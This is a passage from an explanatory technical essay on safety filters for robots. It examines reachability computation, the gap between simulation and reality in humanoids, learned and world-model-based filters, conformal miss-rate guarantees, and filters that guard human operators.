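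Switching also makes the calculation larger. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the grid method to machines that switch between sets of equations, called modes, and shows that the work grows with the square of the number of modes. If each of eight points under a humanoid's feet can be off the floor, stuck to it or sliding, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 modes. The square of that is about 43 million, which must then be multiplied by the work the grid itself requires. No algorithm can compute the exact unsafe set for every such machine, however long it runs.

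Simulators simplify physics to run faster. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), most treat objects as rigid, simplify their surfaces, and leave out much of how real motors behave and how soft materials deform. In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) compared the contact calculations in common simulators and found that some of the simplifications can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

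The size of a simulator's error depends on the kind of contact. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three simulators with recordings of a cube tossed onto a table. The simulators reproduced landings without a bounce surprisingly well, but generally failed to reproduce bounces. When the two-legged robot Cassie landed from a jump, the simulators captured its overall motion, but differences between the real robot and its simulated version limited their accuracy.

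More recent simulated tests still have contact problems. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), a simulated robot often puts an object down correctly, but an error in the simulator's contact calculation then sends the object flying, and the test records a failure. The scripted demonstrations supplied with the test fail in the same way. This error makes the robot look worse than it is, but a filter's designer can't assume that every error will be as harmless.

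### One push, repeated 2,000 times

Even a perfect contact calculation would leave some error, because no robot can measure its surroundings exactly. In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) measured how much this matters. An industrial arm pushed a steel block, nine centimetres square, 15 centimetres in a straight line at two centimetres per second, pressing off-centre so that the block turned as it slid. The arm's position was accurate to 0.1 millimetres, and the cameras located the block to within half a millimetre. The researchers repeated this push 2,000 times, and did so on four surfaces.

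The table gives the standard deviation of the block's final position, in millimetres and as a share of the distance it moved. The last column compares the average final position with the prediction of an established model of pushing.

| Surface | Standard deviation | Share of distance moved | Model's miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delrin (hard plastic) | 3.4 mm | 5.2% | 47 mm |
| ABS (hard plastic) | 5.5 mm | 7.1% | 31 mm |
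| Plywood | 8.1 mm | 8.0% | 6 mm |
| Polyurethane (rubbery) | 11.7 mm | 12.5% | 13 mm |

The model was most wrong on Delrin, where the block behaved most consistently. A better model, or a simple correction from a few recorded pushes, could remove most of the 47-millimetre error. The 3.4-millimetre scatter would remain, because pushes with identical instrument readings ended differently.

The scatter is also hard to turn into an error bound. On ABS the final positions formed at least three clusters instead of a bell curve. With a bell curve, a margin of a few standard deviations covers nearly every case. When the shape of the distribution is unknown, engineers can use Chebyshev's inequality, but it gives very wide margins. Covering 999 pushes in 1,000 requires a margin of almost 32 standard deviations. On ABS that is 17 centimetres, about twice the 8 centimetres or so that the block moved.

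Yu and colleagues also measured friction and found that it varied from place to place on the same sheet and changed with use, although school physics treats it as a constant for each pair of materials. After 100 passes of the block, friction on Delrin had fallen by 22% because the rubbing polished the surface. For a cart whose braking depends on its grip, a loss of that size would add nearly 30% to the stopping distance. On polyurethane, friction was 50% higher in some directions than in others, and its coefficient rose from about 0.3 at low speeds to around 1.0 at high speeds.

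A robot can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing its actions well. *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017) shows one series of pushes that the sensors could not distinguish but whose results were far apart, and another whose results were closer together. A robot clearing a shelf could, where possible, choose pushes with predictable results.

### Humanoids in simulation and on the floor

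Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInsight II*, compared a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, with the real robot. They chose 25 movements that the simulated robot had always completed and ran each three times on the real one. With each of two versions of the same controller, the joints strayed about 22% further from their intended positions on the real robot than in simulation.

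Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, had peaks 17% to 36% higher on the real robot than in simulation. Sharp jolts like these wear out gears. The peaks were measured at the 95th percentile, so the worst jolts were higher still. Average joint acceleration, however, was 9% to 23% lower on the real robot, so an engineer who looked only at that figure might conclude that the simulator overstates the strain on the joints.

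Even the 22% figure only compares how far the simulated and real joints each strayed from the intended movement. The simulator's error is the distance between the simulated and real joints. With one version of the controller, the simulated joints were off by 0.13 radians and the real ones by 0.16. The two could have been 0.03 radians apart if they strayed in the same direction, or 0.29 radians (nearly 17 degrees) apart if they strayed in opposite directions.

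The gap between simulation and reality also varies greatly from robot to robot. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) commanded seven kinds of humanoid to walk forwards at 0.6 m/s for ten seconds. The error in their speed was between 27% and 108% larger than in simulation. The Dobot Atom had the largest increase. The simulator predicted an error of 0.063 m/s, or 63 centimetres over the ten seconds, but the real robot's error averaged 131 centimetres. Xue and colleagues attribute the large gaps in full-size humanoids to their gearing and looser joints, but two smaller models also had large gaps. A manufacturer therefore can't take an error limit from another robot, even one of similar size.

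A model's worst errors are expensive to measure because they tend to occur in the movements that strain a robot most. *ASAP* (2025) recorded energetic movements on the G1 robot to learn a correction for its simulator, but the motors overheated and two robots broke. This left too little data to correct all 23 joints, so *ASAP* concentrated on the ankles, where a mechanical linkage is particularly hard to model.

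### Simulators that are good enough for training

Controllers trained in these same simulators can work on real humanoids. The seven robots in Xue and colleagues' experiments completed all their tasks with a controller that had learned only in simulation. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), a controller went straight from the simulator to a G1 and kept the robot balanced while people pushed and dragged it. The robot could also squat on a soft mattress, a surface that was not part of the training. *AGILE* (2026) describes humanoids that learned to stand up, dance and do other tasks in simulation and then did them in reality. These results raise the question of how much the measured errors matter.

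Walking controllers can tolerate some error in the simulator partly because they sense the robot's actual state many times a second. If a foot lands two centimetres from where the simulator would have put it, the controller adjusts the next step, so small errors don't build up. Engineers also vary quantities such as friction and mass between simulated runs. The controller learns to handle a range of slightly different robots, and the real one only has to be similar to them. During the development of *AGILE*, most failures came from badly modelled motors and contacts or from movements too aggressive for real motors, and the researchers addressed them partly through this kind of variation. However, the wheeled-humanoid study notes that controllers trained this way often move conservatively.

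A controller can learn from a model that is right often enough, but a guarantee needs a limit on the model's worst error, including in states that nobody has tried. Successful trials can't provide that limit. If a robot completes 100 trials without a failure, the usual statistical rule allows 95% confidence that it fails less than 3% of the time. A robot that does one such task every five minutes and fails 3% of the time would fail about every three hours. Success at one task also may not carry over to another. The robot could squat on the mattress, but the researchers think that stable walking there would require dedicated training.

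The objection defeats a cruder version of the premise, because a deployer who would accept a low, measured failure rate could sensibly build a filter on one of these simulators. But none of the measurements provides a proven limit, let alone a tight one, on the error in simulating a complete humanoid. The fourth premise holds for legged robots and for work that depends on contact, but it is much less convincing for a cart on a dry floor or an arm that touches nothing.

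### Smaller models with wider margins

Engineers can make a limit easier to prove by using a model that predicts less. To keep a humanoid from bumping into people, a filter can treat it as a point that moves across the floor at the commanded speed, while the walking controller handles the legs. This reduces the 70 state variables to three (two coordinates and a heading), few enough to make even a grid-based computation practical.

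The robot doesn't walk exactly as commanded, so the filter has to add a margin for the difference. If the speed can be wrong by 0.13 m/s and the filter looks two seconds ahead, the margin is 26 centimetres. That much room is easy to find in a wide corridor but not in a narrow doorway. On a G1 robot, Yang and colleagues tried a barrier filter that ignored the difference. The robot either hit the obstacle or stayed so far from it that reaching the goal took almost twice as long.

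A simple model also limits what the filter can protect against. A model that treats the robot as a gliding point can't represent falling, so the failure set can't include it. A 40-kilogram humanoid could therefore topple onto somebody even though the filter had met its guarantee up to the fall.

### Corrections learned from six minutes of walking

Yang and colleagues' filter, SHIELD, still models the robot as a gliding point but learns how the real robot departs from that model. They recorded about six minutes of walking with each of two controllers, the manufacturer's and their own. From these recordings, a neural network learned to use the robot's last four states and commands to predict the average difference between commanded and actual motion, and how much that difference varies.

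SHIELD first subtracts the average. If the robot tends to drift left, it steers a little to the right. It then changes the command as little as possible while requiring that

h(predicted next position) − (λ/2) × variance ≥ α × h(present position)

Here h is a safety margin that grows with the distance to the nearest obstacle, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this margin must remain after each step. The variance measures the scatter in the direction of the obstacle, and λ depends on how sharply h curves. The filter keeps the robot further from the obstacle when it walks erratically, because the variance rises, and lets it pass closer when it walks steadily. The filter thus adjusts the trade-off between error and conservatism during the walk instead of always using the worst case.

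In tests, the G1 got past fixed obstacles without touching them. Outdoors, it kept clear of pedestrians even when the operator steered it straight at them by joystick.

The guarantee is weaker than the cart's. It limits the probability that the robot enters the failure set within a certain number of steps, and it depends on the largest variance and the largest difference between the expected and actual safety margin in one step. Yang and colleagues estimate the variance from their recordings and the largest difference from the longest footstep they measured. Their six minutes of recorded walking may well not include the worst stumble the robot would have in a year.

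The permitted risk also adds up quickly. In the researchers' simulations, the guarantee covers ten steps at a time, which is a tenth of a second. If a designer permits a risk of one in 1,000 per period, the permitted risks add up to 100% after 1,000 periods, or 100 seconds, and the guarantee no longer limits the risk. The simulated robot violated its limits much less often than the setting allowed, so the true risk is presumably far lower, but the proof doesn't establish that.

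Still, six minutes of data is cheap, and the method requires no equations for the legs or the walking controller. (Some other filters learn the entire model from data, not just a correction to it.)

### Testing an action on thousands of simulated boxes

A robot about to lift an unfamiliar box may have good equations and lack only values for the box's mass and slipperiness. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, test the planned movement on many possible boxes before the robot makes it. In their experiment, run entirely in simulation, one arm picks up a box and hands it to another.

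Simulating the whole movement for every possible box would take too long. The software therefore simulates it once, using its best guess about the box, and picks out the riskiest moments. One came during the lift, when the box was close to slipping. The other came just after the handover, when the second arm's motors were working hard to stop the falling box. The software then recalculates only these two moments for every combination of 48 masses and 48 levels of friction, 2,304 in all.

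Each combination gets a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the box slips or the motors reach their limit. The risk score is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each combination is. Johansson and colleagues accept a movement only if all its scores are below 0.75. The slipping risk scored 0.733 and passed, but the motor risk scored 0.781, so the filter would have rejected the movement.

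A robot could then reduce the uncertainty with a probing action, such as lifting the box slightly to estimate its weight. The researchers imitated the result of such a probe by narrowing the ranges of mass and friction themselves. The scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the movement passed. This shows how useful the information would be, but the test did not measure how accurately a real robot could obtain it.

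The limit of 0.75 is very permissive. If the box slipped in half of all cases and used 40% of the available grip in the others, the score would be 0.7 and the robot would go ahead. This kind of average guarantees only that the probability of failure is no higher than the score. Even after the probing, this bound allows failure in more than a third of cases. Designers could fix this fairly easily by counting the combinations that fail instead of averaging over all of them.

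Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no absolute guarantee. It assumes a perfect model of the robot and needs a separate fallback action, which they did not build. The number of combinations to check also grows as the number of grid cells did. Six unknown quantities with 48 values each give about 12 billion combinations. They estimate that a computer running 100 simulations in parallel could check up to a million in the time the movement takes, which is enough for three unknown quantities.

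Probing would help simpler robots too. At the start of each shift, the warehouse cart could brake hard once in an empty stretch of aisle. If it measured a deceleration of 1.9 m/s², it could keep a gap of 1.05 metres instead of 1.67, at least until it reached a dustier patch of floor.

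## Safety filters learned from data

A test stop at the start of a shift supplies one number for a model that engineers have already written. For a walking humanoid or an open bag of sweets, engineers may have no usable model. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to estimate danger, either by trial and error in a simulator or from recordings of a real robot. These filters prevent many accidents, but they may still need an accurate model at an earlier stage.

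### A danger score for every action

A network can learn, through trial and error, a danger score for each action the robot might take in its present state. The score is the greatest harm that will occur if the robot takes that action and then does its best to avoid harm. For the cart, harm can be how far it goes past the worker's position, so a negative number means it stops short.

Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s, is 1.5 metres from a stationary worker, and chooses an action every half second. If it brakes fully, it stops after one metre, so braking scores −0.5. If it keeps rolling, it covers one metre before its next decision and another while braking, so rolling scores +0.5. The filter allows only actions that score zero or less, so it makes the cart brake.

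This is the safety value from reachability analysis with the sign reversed and a separate figure for each action. The network learns it from the rule

score(state, action) = max{harm now, lowest score available from the next state}

During training, the robot tries an action, and the software records the state that follows and moves the network's estimate towards the right-hand side of the rule. Over many repetitions, high scores spread backwards from collisions to the actions that led to them. Nobody has to write an equation for the next state. However, the robot has to collide with things very often, so researchers usually train it in a simulator.

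### A humanoid that falls away from people

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained such a filter for the 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid. One network estimates the danger score. Another proposes the least dangerous action, because there are far too many combinations of joint commands to score them all. A third is the filter itself, which receives the task policy's action and returns a corrected one. Its training minimises

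(size of the correction)² + λ × (predicted danger above the permitted level)

The first term discourages needless interference and the second discourages danger. The researchers raise λ during training until safety takes priority. If every available action is dangerous, the formula favours the least harmful one, so the robot needs no separate fallback action. The result depends heavily on λ. In a simpler test, a point slides along a line and earns more reward outside the permitted stretch. Using a quarter of the final λ in this test cut the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%.

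In the main test, a simulated robot walked at commanded speeds near zones that represented people. A walk counted as safe if no part of the robot's body entered a zone. The baseline was a barrier-function filter that, like SHIELD, simplifies the robot to a gliding point. The baseline's gain works like γ in the cart's barrier function, so a higher gain lets the robot approach a zone faster. Each row of the table covers 4,096 walks.

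| Filter | Safe walks | Walks that entered a zone | Task score, compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 804 | 100% |
| Simplified model, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2 | 86% |
| Simplified model, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2 | 90% |
| Simplified model, gain 1 | 99.71% | 12 | 97% |
| Simplified model, gain 5 | 94.80% | 213 | 98% |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2 | 97% |

The simplified filter matched FAITH's safety only at its two most cautious settings, where the robot performed its task less well. At its least cautious setting, about one walk in twenty entered a zone. At a gain of 1, it matched FAITH's task score but had 12 violations to FAITH's 2. A crude model therefore provided most of the protection, and learning removed most of the few remaining violations.

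In a harder test, the robot received a push at the start of each run. FAITH kept 85.45% of these runs safe, compared with 21.53% without a filter and 84.52% for the best simplified filter. The gap between the two filters could be due to chance, but the robot behaves differently with each after a strong push. With FAITH, it gives up its balance and falls away from the person, which lowers its task score by about a third. The simplified filter can't produce this response because its model doesn't include falling.

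Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee. Their tests do not account for how hard the robot hits a person. They demonstrated the filter on a real G1, with boxes in place of a person, but did not count failures or measure the effects of sensor noise and delay. The 99.95% figure therefore applies only to the simulator in which the filter was trained.

### Where the model went

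Zhang and colleagues call their method model-free because the filter contains no equations of motion. But the simulator does contain them, and the filter can inherit its errors. Li and colleagues compared a real G1 with a simulated one and found that such errors can be considerable.

*λ-Reachability* (2026) reports a partial check on real hardware. A safety value learned in simulation was applied to recordings of a real G1 robot being pushed or having balls thrown at it. For the pushes, the value depended on the robot's noisy sensors, and the best setting looked only about two steps ahead on average. Looking further ahead worked better for the balls, because a motion-capture system tracked their smooth, predictable paths. Sensor noise on a real robot can therefore shorten the warning a learned filter gives.

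Sue and colleagues had a more serious problem with their soft robotic limb. Electric current heats four metal coils, which contract and bend the silicone, and the coils then cool passively. The researchers had no workable equation linking the current to the limb's position, so they recorded random movements, trained a simulator on them, and trained the filter in that simulator. Their best simulator had a typical error of about 15 degrees, although the limb was supposed to stay within 30 degrees of straight. Safer actions get higher scores, and in theory the filter should allow any action that scores above zero. On the real limb, the researchers had to raise this threshold to 90, which kept the limb within its limits but made the filter very conservative. The simulator's error made a larger safety margin necessary, just as the uncertain braking figure meant that the cart had to keep a longer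 distance.

An accurate model can also be used entirely before deployment. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) made photorealistic digital copies of an outdoor area, a lobby and a library. In each copy, a barrier-function filter took obstacle positions directly from the simulation and corrected a wheeled robot's actions. A neural network learned to imitate these corrections from camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed action, much as the Blocker learned from a person.

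The researchers then made 180 runs with a real robot at the three sites, half of them with the filter. Of the 90 runs in each group, 51 ended in a collision without the filter and 19 with it, while the number that ran out of time rose from 2 to 9. The robot carries no map or dynamics model, but the method needs a digital copy of each site and a separate round of training for it. A warehouse that often moves its racks could have to pay for this work repeatedly.

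### World models and a bag of sweets

Some hazards are difficult even to simulate. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The bag is soft, and the cameras can't see all the sweets inside it.

They used a world model, a neural network trained on recorded data to predict what the robot will sense after an action. The model compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a latent safety filter runs its checks on these numbers. Building this filter for the bag took five steps.

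1. The researchers recorded 1,300 sequences of images and actions. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag without a spill, and in 150 it spilled sweets.
2. The world model learned to predict the next latent state from recent ones and the robot's action.
3. People marked the images that showed a spill, and a classifier learned to recognise the corresponding latent states. These form the failure set.
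4. A further network learned a safety value by trial and error, with the world model as its simulator. A grid was out of the question because each latent state contains about 98,000 numbers.
5. On the real robot, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action, 15 times a second. If the predicted state's safety value is too low, a learned safety policy takes over.

The fourth step lets the filter detect danger before a spill happens. A spill is visible only once sweets are on the table, but a sharp tug on the bottom of the bag can make it unavoidable before then. In a simulated task with blocks that could topple, the safety value indicated danger at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

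To test the filter, the researchers deliberately trained a bad task policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, so nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle each. The drop is large, though 15 runs is a small sample. The filter did not interfere with a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

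The researchers also replayed a movement known to cause spills, using different bags. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, although it had trained only on red ones. It failed with classic and peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the similarity between the bags, but that the world model predicted the M&Ms bags would move like Skittles bags. If so, the filter failed because its dynamics model, though learned from data, was wrong.

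A world model also needs examples of failure, since the filter can protect only against outcomes that the model can predict. More recordings can't supply information that the robot's sensors don't capture. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot whose ordinary camera can't measure temperature, so the filter may miss overheating even as it happens. The camera can detect a spill, but if its images don't show whether a closed bottle is full, the filter can't reliably predict the spill.

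### Predictions that are confidently wrong

A world model still produces a prediction when it has no relevant data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that had to avoid two areas. The recordings never showed the car entering one of them. For a car entering that area, the world model predicted a jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A filter that relies on this prediction will allow the car to drive into the area.

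One remedy is to train several networks to make the same prediction. Their predictions tend to be similar where recordings are plentiful and to differ where recordings are scarce. The filter treats large differences as a failure, so it steers the robot away from situations that the recordings don't cover.

Predictions can agree and still be wrong, however. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch where a simulated car moved 1.5 times faster than in training. They tested Nakamura and colleagues' filter, Seo and colleagues' filter, and ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold when the safety value doesn't match a later estimate. All three kept rating the car as safe until it was too late to avoid a crash. The networks in Seo and colleagues' filter had learned from the same recordings, and their predictions differed no more inside the patch than outside it. ACoFi compared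 two estimates from the same mistaken model, so it detected little mismatch.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one observed through the robot's sensors a moment later. The distance between the two is the prediction error. From past errors, the filter sets a radius that the next error should exceed only one time in five. It then uses the lowest safety value among all latent states within that radius of the new prediction. When predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost normally, but poor predictions widen the radius, so the filter also allows for outcomes much worse than the one predicted.

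The radius starts at a fixed upper limit, the most cautious setting, because there are no past errors to base it on. As errors accumulate, the filter sets the radius large enough to cover a target share of them, initially 80%. After each step, the target rises by four percentage points if the error exceeded the radius and falls by one point if it did not. Four errors within the radius therefore offset one outside it, which keeps the long-run share of errors outside the radius at one in five. The upper limit prevents the filter from including states that are too far from any plausible one.

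On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time. The warehouse cart on a dusty floor would be a harder case, because the method can detect only model errors that affect what the robot is already doing. While the cart rolls at a steady speed, weak brakes cause no prediction error, so the filter would not become cautious until the cart braked.

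### Tomatoes, vases and unfinished tasks

Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 recordings that had ended in failure and 20 that had ended in success, each under three conditions and with four filters, for a total of 480 runs. In the first condition, the movements resembled the training data, and every filter rescued many of the failing runs.

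In the second condition, the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan. The new filter and the one by Seo and colleagues prevented most of these failures, while ACoFi and the filter by Nakamura and colleagues prevented few. In the third, the world model received camera images that were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old. The new filter still rescued a substantial number of runs, twice as many as the best of the other filters.

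Replayed recordings are a limited test because the task policy doesn't respond when the filter changes the robot's movement. A simulation in which an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase gave a better picture of how the filter's interventions affect the task. When Cao and Bansal introduced timing errors or delayed the images, their filter completed more tasks than any other and had far fewer failures than ACoFi or Nakamura and colleagues' filter. But it left more tasks unfinished. After the filter pulled the arm back from the vase, the task policy, which hadn't been trained to resume after an interruption, sometimes failed to continue.

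Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures under these conditions, but it often stalled the arm. It classified so many situations as unfamiliar that it repeatedly handed control to the safety policy. Leaving a task unfinished is better than breaking a vase, but in a workplace a person may have to restart the arm, and each restart reduces the labour the filter saves.

The additional search also takes computing time. The new filter needs about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but less than the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps a second.

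### When safe and dangerous states look alike

A latent safety filter can also be too cautious because the compression has discarded information it needs. If a clear aisle and an aisle with a worker in it produce the same latent state, the filter must make the same decision in both. To protect the worker, it has to stop the cart in the clear aisle too.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) developed a way to measure how often this happens. They group recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken in similar latent states. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to refuse the dangerous one. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous action. The researchers prove that such a filter must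 refuse at least this share of safe actions to catch every dangerous action in the data.

The researchers tested three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a movable block. Only the camera showed where the block was. In the first design, the filter used the world model's latent state. In the second, the world model also learned from the safety labels. In the third, a separate encoder learned from the safety labels alone. They set each filter to miss about 2% of dangerous actions.

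| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| World model, trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

The filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because their decisions could vary within a cell. With the separate encoder, the robot reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of all runs that ended in contact with a wall or the block fell from 48% to 7%.

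To find out why the first design did so badly, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block. In each pair, the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the world model's latent state treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and allowing it in the other 116. The world model had learned to predict the ball's motion but discarded information about the block, although the block was clearly visible in its images.

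This test used one maze and one world model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. It still suggests some conservatism is avoidable. A deployer can add an encoder that keeps the details relevant to safety, without retraining the robot's planning model.

### Filters that take instructions in words

Most learned filters have a fixed failure set, so a filter trained to prevent spills doesn't protect a vase unless it is retrained. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a latent safety filter that accepts an image of the situation to avoid. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained one that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle".

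They tested it on a simulated arm whose task policy ignored the instructions. In one task the arm moved a block to a target area, and in the other it wiped dirt off a table. Each figure in the results table comes from 50 scenes. For comparison, they trained a second version of the filter that received the objects' exact positions instead of camera images.

| Filter | Collisions, moving | Blocks delivered | Collisions, wiping | Dirt wiped |
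|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Instructed in words, with cameras | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |
| Given exact positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |

The filter with cameras prevented some collisions but greatly interfered with the robot's work. In the wiping task, the arm still hit a forbidden object in 72% of scenes and removed hardly any dirt. Giving the filter exact positions reduced collisions but didn't improve the wiping much, so poor vision explains only part of the problem.

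The filter did respond to the wording of the instruction. In separate tests of the moving task, the task policy steered the arm directly at an object. The arm touched the object 26% of the time when the instruction named it as forbidden, and 74% of the time when it didn't. For kinds of object absent from the filter's training data, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones.

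Training such a filter also requires a way to tell whether a state breaks the rule. Tabbara and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 250 images that showed a failure and 250 that didn't. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures. Another recognised 85.6% but wrongly flagged nearly two-thirds of the safe images. The researchers therefore used exact distances from the simulator to define failure. Newer models may do better, and even imperfect ones could suggest labels for people to check.

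### What a statistical guarantee promises

None of these results establishes a limit on how often a filter will miss a hazard. Conformal calibration can provide one without equations of motion. Engineers use the network to assign danger scores to dangerous actions that it did not see in training, then set the filter's threshold so that it would have blocked nearly all of them.

Mootz and colleagues used 598 dangerous actions, each from a different recorded run, and allowed a miss rate of 2%. They multiplied 0.02 by 599, the number of recorded actions plus one, and rounded the result down to 11. The eleventh-lowest score became the threshold, and the filter refuses any action that scores at or above it. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold and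 is missed is therefore 11 in 599, or 1.8%. On fresh recordings, the three filters missed between 1.8% and 2.1% of dangerous actions, which is consistent with the limit.

The ranking argument holds no matter how poor the network is. If the network can't distinguish danger from safety, the filter meets the limit by blocking almost everything, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the filter is useful.

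This is a partial exception to the argument's third premise, because the limit on missed hazards comes from data and not from a dynamics model. The limit depends on future hazards resembling the recorded ones instead of on the model being correct. It also covers only whether the filter refuses a dangerous action, and the robot still has to do something safe instead. In the maze, the ball brakes, and the researchers confirmed in 2,500 simulated trials that braking brought it to rest without a later collision. If dust weakened the cart's brakes, its filter could refuse every dangerous action early enough for the brakes as they were when its data was recorded, and the cart could still hit the worker.

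Even when the assumptions hold, the limit applies to the average miss rate across all dangerous actions. In the maze, the filter on the world model's latent state missed 1.8% of all dangerous actions but 15.3% of those in which the block was the hazard. The overall rate was low because most dangerous actions involved the walls, which the filter handled well. Similarly, a warehouse filter could meet a 2% limit by recognising nearly every rack, even if it missed many of the people.

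The limit also applies per dangerous action, not per hour of work. If a cart proposes one dangerous action an hour, a filter with a 2% miss rate lets one through about every 50 hours. Across a fleet of 100 such carts, the filters would let through two an hour.

It is difficult to ensure that what the robot encounters in use will resemble the calibration data, partly because the filter changes what the robot does. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, but a planner chooses actions for a purpose and may reach different kinds of danger. Cao and Bansal note that their own method has a similar problem if the calibration data contain no recovery movements, because the filter will cause many of them.

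Different filters' conformal guarantees may also cover different things. Seo and colleagues calibrate their threshold so that the filter rarely mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one. This limits false alarms, but not how often the filter overlooks an unfamiliar situation.

Cao and Bansal's theorem gives a probabilistic limit on how often the error exceeds the radius around each prediction. With the settings for the tomato experiment, there is at least a 75% chance that this happens in no more than 45% of steps plus an allowance, which shrinks as the run gets longer and is about 11 percentage points for a ten-second run. The theorem does not limit how many tomatoes miss the bin, and Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

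A stricter limit on the miss rate requires more recorded dangerous actions for calibration. Engineers need at least 49 to guarantee a miss rate of at most 2%, and at least 999 to guarantee at most one in 1,000. Each kind of hazard that must have its own limit requires a separate set of the same size. If a warehouse cart proposes one dangerous action an hour, collecting 999 takes about 1,000 hours, and somebody or something has to stop the cart each time.

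## Using people and filters together

A warehouse needs people to guard the cart during those 1,000 hours of recorded driving and to restart it when the finished filter stops it needlessly. Most deployers therefore use both people and filters. The combinations differ in whether a person or the filter makes the final decision about what the robot does.

When a person drives a robot, a filter can change each command before it reaches the motors. A robot can also work alone and call a supervisor when its software has low confidence in what to do. The supervisor's answer then normally determines what the robot does next, although Waymo's cars can reject it. People can also work offline, where they label failures, set limits and review incidents. They decide the rules, and the software applies them to each action without human input.

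### A filter that guards a human operator

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), Liu, Hou and colleagues had an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset move the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid. The task was to operate one of two neighbouring wall switches with a tool on the robot's right wrist, without touching the other switch.

Before the attempts, the robot's head camera measured the scene, and the software represented the walls and the wrong switch as boxes. It did not put a box around the chosen switch because the tool had to touch it. A barrier-function filter checked the operator's command about 50 times a second. The tool had to stay at least 5 centimetres from every box, and each step could use up at most 35% of the remaining margin. If the operator kept pushing towards the wrong switch at the 5-centimetre limit, the arm returned to its starting pose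 and waited for a restart.

The researchers made six attempts from each of two standing positions. Each time, the operator tried to work the chosen switch and then deliberately steered the tool towards the other one. The tool never touched the wrong switch, and the operator worked the right one in 10 of the 12 attempts. The two failures came when the operator changed targets and couldn't reach the new one. The filter changed 8% of commands at one position and 27% at the other, probably because the tool started much closer to the wrong switch there (12 centimetres instead of 28).

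Twelve attempts without an error are weak evidence, since they only rule out an error rate above about 22% with 95% confidence. The switches carried no current, and the researchers made no unfiltered attempts on the real robot for comparison. In a separate simulation of pressing a button, the filter avoided forbidden contact in all nine runs, while unfiltered control avoided it in five.

In one real attempt, the tool moved past the edge of a box, where the software's distance calculation no longer worked, and the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator ordered it back. The filter also depends on the operator to choose the right switch. If the operator chose the wrong one, the filter would let the tool reach that switch and keep it away from the right one.

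A filter can correct a person gently and early, or forcefully at the last moment. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 83 people in a car-racing simulator. For 29 people, a last-resort filter took full control at the edge of the unsafe set, like the cart's reachability switch. Another 29 had a smooth filter, which works like a barrier function, and the remaining 25 had no filter. Both filters used the same neural network, trained by trial and error in the simulator.

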